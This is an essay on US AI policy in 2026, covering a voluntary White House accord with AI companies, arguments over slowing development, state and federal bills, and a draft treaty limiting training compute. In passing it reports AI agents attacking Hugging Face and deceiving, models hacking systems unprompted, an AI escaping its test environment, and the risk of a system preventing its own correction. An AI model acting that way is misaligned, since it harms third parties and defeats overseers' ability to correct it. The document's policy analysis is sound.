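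Trump is right that he has some power already. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes how the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The White House evidently doesn't think every AI risk is a hoax. But it had to use export control law, which is meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, because the country has no law on AI safety. Officials also have to know about a danger before they can act on it, and an order Trump signed that same month let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. The order's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), says government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them".

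David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, told companies that they could slow down whenever they liked but should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Häggström, who fears AI far more than Sacks does, also wants Anthropic to act without waiting for its rivals. They differ on what should happen if a company chooses not to, since Sacks would leave the choice to the company.

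### The four layers of control

The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Six executives signed it with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Sam Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

The White House's other name for the accord, the Accord on Super Intelligence, is misleading. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use. "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title therefore means AI in general, including today's chatbots, not AI far beyond human ability.

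The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models then commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** Staff monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They must also make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
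2. **An internal checking team.** A team with enough authority makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent members of the company's board receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

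Suppose a company uses a program to watch for agents that escape their test environment. The staff who run the tests operate the program. The checking team tries it to see whether it raises an alert and whether anyone responds. The outside auditor repeats this check, and the board committee reads both sets of results. Banks manage risk in much the same way, so that no one has to rely on the people running a control to report that it works.

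According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor in the third layer assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the controls are strict enough or whether the model is safe, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as it intended. The auditor also gets much less access than embedded evaluators have at Anthropic.

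Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. A stronger checking team or an attentive board committee might have overruled them, but none of the four layers requires a company to stop a test, a training run or a release while it fixes a problem.

### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Courts enforce a constitution, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for breaking it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

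The accord could still matter in court indirectly, because regulators can sue over deceptive promises, as California has done in OpenAI's case. If a company falsely told customers that it had all four layers in place, a regulator could use the signed promise against it. Proving a breach would be hard, though, because the text requires "robust" controls without defining them. Trump's signature also doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law when they meet to agree on safety standards, as they promised to do regularly.

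The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. They set no date or condition for legislation, and none of them promised to support a bill.

That vagueness allowed people with opposite aims to welcome the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks treated the job as done, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Amodei called it only "a start". Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, safety helps a chip maker sell the technology and is no reason to build it more slowly. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Amodei also said "We can win safely" if the companies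 and the president did this right. The accord gave him outside checks and a hint of future law, but no part of his plan to limit speed.

### The 2023 commitments and the months after signing

In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia joined that September, so xAI is the only signatory of the 2026 accord that had not made the earlier commitments.

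| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 7 at first, later 16 | 6 |
| **Outside checks** | Experts test models before release | An auditor checks the company's controls |
| **Public reporting** | Companies report what models can do and where they fall short | Not required |
| **Protecting model weights from theft** | A specific commitment | No specific commitment |
| **Oversight by the board** | Not included | An independent committee |
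| **Penalties** | None | None |

The accord is better than the earlier promises on who inside a company must answer for safety, but it loses the public reporting that let outsiders check those promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't disclose, so the study measures disclosure better than it measures safety.

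The 2023 promises led to binding rules that lasted less than 15 months. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because a president can impose or remove such requirements quickly, the signatories will need Congress if they want the four layers to outlast Trump's term.

Since signing the accord, Anthropic has admitted evaluators from METR, cut off live web access for its own evaluations and held back the general release of new advanced models, and OpenAI has proposed limits on capability. These steps fit the accord, and some go well beyond it, but the accord probably caused few of them. Seventeen days before the signing, for example, Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators. The accord doesn't require Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI to disclose whether they have built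 any of the four layers, so they may have built all of them or none.

### The argument from China's lead

The administration wants speed mainly because it believes AI will decide which country leads the world. Its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, predicts that whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap the economic and security rewards". This is plausible, because countries that build their businesses and armed forces on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch, and the same would be true of Chinese ones. The administration has therefore pushed for both faster development at home and more exports since it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) records the plan's full title, which begins with "Winning the Race".

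Simple arithmetic supports the case against America slowing down alone better than Trump's slogans do. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China. The table shows how long they could go slowly before China caught up, and how much later they would reach a given level of AI as a result.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until China draws level | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
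| 75% | 100% | 24 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |

If China continues at full speed, America can gain only as much time as its lead by slowing down, however gradually it does so. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but with a six-month lead, America could gain only six months before China caught up.

In the last row, China slows down as well. Lifland and Halstead argue that this might happen without any agreement, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. An agreement would do more, because if both countries slowed down equally, the lead would never shrink and so would not limit the extra time. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against slowing down together. But Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi,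 according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

He may doubt that China would keep its word, which is reasonable if nobody can check. But he has to weigh that doubt against the chance that the winner of the AI race can't control what it has built.

### The cost of delay

People who want faster AI development, sometimes called accelerationists, see over-caution and regulation as barriers that do more harm than good (Fortune, 2025). The strongest version of this argument is about people who are ill or poor now. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means some six million deaths that could have been prevented. If AI also added one percentage point to annual economic growth, a year's delay would leave the world economy about 1% smaller in each later year than it would have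 been, a loss of more than $1 trillion a year at today's size.

These are serious losses, and supporters of a slowdown should count them. Their best reply is to count the lives a delay could save in the same way. With about eight billion people in the world, a one-year delay that leads to six million deaths would still be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would end death altogether, so that a year's delay meant 60 million deaths, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

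Whether a delay would achieve that depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the extra time would remove. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year of alignment work would remove a tenth of that, expects the year to cut the risk by one percentage point, enough to justify the delay in both cases. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would have to believe the year removed three quarters of it to justify even the smaller loss. These calculations leave out future generations, which would favour caution, and the effects of poverty, which would favour speed.

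They also assume that slowing frontier AI development would delay every benefit by the same amount, which is too pessimistic. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and new drugs would still need years of clinical trials however quickly an AI system designed them.

### Are the risks speculative or manageable?

If the risk is tiny, the previous argument favours speed, so it matters a great deal whether Trump is right that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". Huang has also dismissed AI risks as overblown. A careful version of their view would point out that no AI system has caused a catastrophe, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did little lasting damage. It would add that engineers usually make a technology safe by using it, finding its faults and fixing them. Rules written in advance may guard against the wrong danger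 and get in the way of the fixes.

The accord that both men signed is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is imaginary. Its first layer requires companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, and Mascellino links that wording to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Those incidents show that models sometimes attack outsiders when nobody has asked them to, but they don't show that AI could take over the world, as some people claim.

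The claim that the risks are manageable is more persuasive, since companies did fix many of these faults. But fixing faults after they appear works only if the faults are visible and the mistakes are survivable. OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the attack, and a more capable system might do irreversible damage in that time. Waiting for faults to appear makes sense for most software, but much less for a system that might be able to prevent its own correction.

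### Who gains from rules

Sacks gave a different reason for distrusting the companies' request. He saw it as "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. For example, an audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million. Sacks also pointed out that the companies had a selfish reason to slow down, because they could face enormous claims for damages if their models enabled a serious cyberattack.

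Trump argued almost the opposite. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin the leading companies, they are hardly a scheme to protect those companies. Sacks's version is more plausible, unless lawmakers exempt small developers.

Voluntary arrangements are open to the same abuse, and arguably more so, because a start-up can at least read a public law and challenge it in court. Under the accord, six established companies will meet to work out safety standards among themselves. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration's earlier voluntary framework, agreed with leading AI companies in August 2026, upset smaller labs because the government kept the rulebook private.

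Sacks is right that the fear of being sued can make a company careful, but it works less well for preventing the worst outcomes. A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no one left to sue.

### Fast capabilities, slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are also sceptical of the most alarming forecasts, but they don't share the administration's view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. But they doubt that society will change as quickly as AI does, because they think people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects society more than its capabilities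 will.

One of their reasons is a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, such as proving a theorem, and open-ended ones, where no one can simply check the answer. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for errors and win patients' trust. If they are right, a year's delay at the frontier would do less harm than accelerationists fear, because hospitals and businesses would still be catching up with the models they already had.

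They want governments to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by fixing insecure software before an attacker finds it or by detecting a new disease early. Trump's accord deals only with what companies do to their own models. Resilience has an advantage over both the accord and a slowdown because it helps even if a foreign developer or a criminal ignores the promises American companies make.

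Their argument about pace is weakest for agents that act without anyone first adopting them. No institution had to change before 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But most of the actions recorded in that attack failed, so ordinary defences can make a difference even against such agents. It is uncertain how long those defences would hold against far more capable agents, and a slowdown would give defenders more time to strengthen them.

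## Binding law, the bills in Congress and the 2026 elections

The White House accord has no penalties, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. California and the European Union can already fine frontier developers under their own laws, but neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that go further. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency cap the growth of AI capability.

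### The rules already in force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model
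- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger
- let employees report serious dangers without punishing them

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its Claude models, but the law may not require them for most of those released in 2026, because each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

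The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that state laws generally require actual harm. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so California could have required a report only if the agents' deception met another part of the definition.

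The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it, so European officials have more power than California's to decide whether a company's precautions are good enough.

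Both laws require developers to write and publish safety frameworks, an approach on which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus. A company could double its models' capability every month and still comply with either law if it completed the required paperwork and managed the risks.

### The attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override state law, a power called pre-emption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use it to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in return. *The moratorium fight continues*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer, reported that a Senate committee rewrote the plan so that states would have to comply with the ban to get certain broadband funding. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

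By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for overriding state laws. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption of state laws so sweeping that it would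 do more harm than good.

The two sponsors then moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with a narrower override of state laws. The bill would still have displaced SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post that otherwise welcomed it.

In June, Anthropic's Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough, and called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block a model. But in October, Politico published a weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous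 release harder to prevent than under existing law. Anthropic promised to revise it within days, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Supporters of pre-emption are reasonably concerned about companies facing different rules in each state. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". How much of a problem the patchwork is depends on whether the rules conflict. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and New York's law gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The cost is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Complying would be much harder if one state required a safeguard that another banned. State rules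 are also open to a democratic objection, since a strict law in California could slow AI development for people in other states who had no vote on it.

Opponents fear losing strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a broad coalition in asking the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and the right of states to set stricter rules. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

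### The three federal proposals

By December the opponents had won most of what they wanted in the text of the bills. In November Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that sets a minimum standard and lets states exceed it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at the start of December. On 2 December, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

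| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department |
| **Who tests models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Power to block a dangerous model** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
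| **Before release** | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet federal safety standards |
| **Limits on capability growth** | None | None | The regulator may impose them |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would write a safety framework that meets minimum federal requirements, and a private, government-licensed verification organisation would assess the developer every six months. The developer would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody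 is injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, endorsed the bill in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. He argued that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with technology that moves faster than any law. Competition could also make verifiers lenient. If developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier may lose customers, just as credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had reason to please the banks whose products they rated. The power to withdraw a licence would help only if the regulator could tell when a verifier had been too lenient. According to PolicyRisk, the July bill protected verifiers from most lawsuits, except those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. It also kept their reports from the public.

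The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem of paid verifiers by putting government staff inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that rule had been in force in July and had covered models still being tested, Hugging Face might have been able to recover its losses from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had been careless. Trahan put forward a separate bill on liability in October.

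The bills would also take effect at different speeds. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

### Which strategy each bill serves

The FRONTIER Act mostly relies on developers. Companies would still decide how to make their models safe, but an outside party would check their work and the government could step in. This is close to what the signatories of the White House accord promised, except that the Act adds a regulator.

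The MONITOR Act would take the decision to release a model away from the company. Schiff had argued in September that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) he called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Waiting for approval would slow releases but not necessarily research, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build a better one. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so requiring a licence to release it would not have stopped them.

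The Trump administration already approves some models informally, so licensing would be a smaller change than it sounds. In the summer, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration then gave the model a "green light" on 8 July. Formal licensing could make this process more predictable. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, members of both parties asked it to explain its legal authority and its criteria for lifting the restrictions (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, a group of senators noted that the official review process was voluntary and asked the administration to help write a law (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). *Check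 Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) gives the usual argument for mandatory checks, which is that the United States already vets many products that could affect health and safety before companies may sell them.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards slowing down AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as compute. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's November outline for legislation, which includes a waiting period for new models, has a similar aim.

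CAISI would have to choose a measure before it could set a limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet agree on one. It would also be allowed, but not required, to set limits. Trump opposes a slowdown and can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, so the agency might never use the power under this administration, though it could under a later one.

No US law can bind China, but the United States would need a way to restrain its own companies if it signed a treaty. The SAFE AI Act would provide the legal power and the inspectors to do this, so it also supports the third strategy, international agreement.

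In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a fourth bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Unlike the ban called for in the 2025 superintelligence statement, this one has no condition for ending, but it would be just as hard to enforce.

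### How the parties divide

Democrats are generally keener on federal rules than Republicans, but each party is split.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says she supports the SAFE AI Act because companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, and because it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs says in the same release that "no industry gets to police itself". Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin sponsored the July FRONTIER Act with Obernolte. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Senator Josh Hawley went further in 2025, when he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing before release, according to Biometric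 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Other Republicans want federal rules mainly to replace state ones. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has campaigned against what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, and the White House has backed him. But Chip Roy, a strongly conservative Republican from the same state, called this kind of pre-emption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Conservatives can distrust the federal government as well as technology companies, so the party's belief in states' rights hinders its leaders' push for pre-emption.

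Democrats disagree about how much to concede. Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam accepted some pre-emption in July to win Republican votes. Beyer and Jacobs disliked the bill for that reason. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a separate bill with the Republican leader, John Thune. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the fight over SB 1047 had helped turn state lawmakers from liability towards transparency.

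Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles in October (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). It calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, but does not mention pre-emption. Adam Thierer, a supporter of lighter regulation, replied that there would be no national framework unless she got serious about it. Her influence has grown since then because she is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate.

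Much of the disagreement within each party is therefore about who should write the rules. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", and so do the Democrats behind the SAFE AI Act. They could probably agree on an emergency power sooner than on what should happen to SB 53.

### Campaign money and the midterm results

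AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the effort behind it.

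These donations make it less clear that the AI industry wants regulation. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against state AI laws, then in November 2026 joined Altman in proposing limits on capability. He may have changed his mind as models improved, or he may always have preferred federal rules. Anthropic's donation is more consistent with its public support for regulation, but the leaked draft bill shows that a company can fund candidates who want strict rules and still lobby for milder ones.

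Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. These results don't show that voters rejected the industry's view of AI, because a group that backed more Democrats would have done well whatever its position on AI, and campaign groups often support candidates who are likely to win anyway. The analysis also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

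The result still matters because it changes who controls the committees and what reaches a vote. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The Democrats will need Republicans like Maloy and Hawley to pass such legislation, which gives supporters of pre-emption a chance to demand its return in exchange for their votes.

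### What voters want

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Hashim and colleagues report that a separate poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Trump's opposition to a slowdown therefore appears to conflict with public opinion.

They are less helpful for choosing between the bills. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, children's use of chatbots or the electricity that data centres consume. Candidates discussed all of these in the campaign, but none of the three bills is mainly about them. "Slowdown" could also mean a joint pause with China, a pause by American companies alone or stricter tests. The preference for safe deployment in AIPI's survey is closer to the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts than to Sanders's bill.

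A policy can also have wide support without deciding many votes. If 70% of voters favour a slowdown but only 2% would change their vote over it, a well-funded opponent could matter more to a candidate than the 70%. Some politicians expect that to change. In articles for Transformer's series on the 2028 election, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, and Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to act.

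### Whether a law would come in time

If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, which would be quick for a law of this size, most of it would take effect in December 2028. In November 2026 Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe something like a one-third", if development continued as it was. If that yearly chance stayed the same, superintelligence would be more likely than not to arrive before most of the law took effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for its own milestone. If its forecasts are right, the 18-month wait would make little difference and would give the regulator time to hire people who understand the technology.

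Some people who share Christiano's fears have given up on legislation. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks this is a mistake, because it leaves them trying to persuade companies to slow down voluntarily, which she calls "a terrible plan". Congress can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, it passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion roughly two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But it was responding to a crisis people could already see, whereas a law on superintelligence has to work before the disaster happens.

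Two other routes could be faster. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. This gives the accord's third layer a deadline, but there is still no legal penalty for missing it.

The other is California, where a report commissioned by Newsom called on 18 November for independent monitors inside AI companies and for state powers to "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Hashim, Irwin and Ford thought in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the state might pass such a law early in 2027, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on it with the legislature from January. California is well placed to enforce one because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its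 decisions could also spread, as Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) about how the state is implementing SB 53.

A state cap would be the first binding limit on the pace of AI development in the United States. The Justice Department would probably challenge it, and companies might move their most advanced research to Texas or abroad. Congress could prevent a move to Texas, but preventing a move abroad would require an agreement with other countries.

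## A draft treaty against superintelligence and how it would be checked

Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop trying to build superintelligence. Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the fullest draft treaty that would require this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the prohibition called for in the 2025 superintelligence statement into 15 articles with numerical limits, inspections and penalties. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign it. The draft is still useful because it shows how much governments would have to control to stop AI development and be sure that others had stopped too.

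### The limits on training, chips and research

The United States and China would run the treaty together and try to bring in all other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. An Executive Council, initially just the two countries, would make decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would coordinate inspections and update the limits as the technology changed.

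| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a new model** | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| **Further training of an existing model** | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| **Any other training** | More than 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve it first |
| **Owning a cluster of AI chips** | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a registered, monitored site |

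An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-equivalent is the same amount of computing power on any chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a cluster that large.

The training limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's, and those laws regulate models above their thresholds without banning them. The treaty would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model. Companies could keep running the models they already have, and the Technical Body could exempt safe projects such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

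If a university wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, it would first show the Technical Body its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would check that the code used only approved techniques, and both would have to agree in writing before training began. The Technical Body could then ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

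The draft would give governments 120 days to find every cluster above the chip threshold and either move it to a registered site or monitor it where it was, although its appendix includes an estimate of up to two years for the smallest clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

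The most contentious part bans some research. Scientists could not look for ways to make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, to spread training across unmonitored sites, or to design more efficient AI chips. Governments would also have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing this work. Research on narrow uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think the treaty would fail without the ban.

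### What 16 chips could do

The largest cluster that a person could own without registering it has 16 H100s. Each performs 989 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for counting operations. A developer could roughly double that by using less precise numbers, but would probably achieve only half the chip's top speed. These effects cancel out, so the cluster would perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 5 × 10²³ a year.

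| Limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| **10²² operations (inspectors must approve)** | 7.3 days |
| **10²³ operations (ban on further training)** | 73 days |
| **10²⁴ operations (ban on training a new model)** | 2 years |

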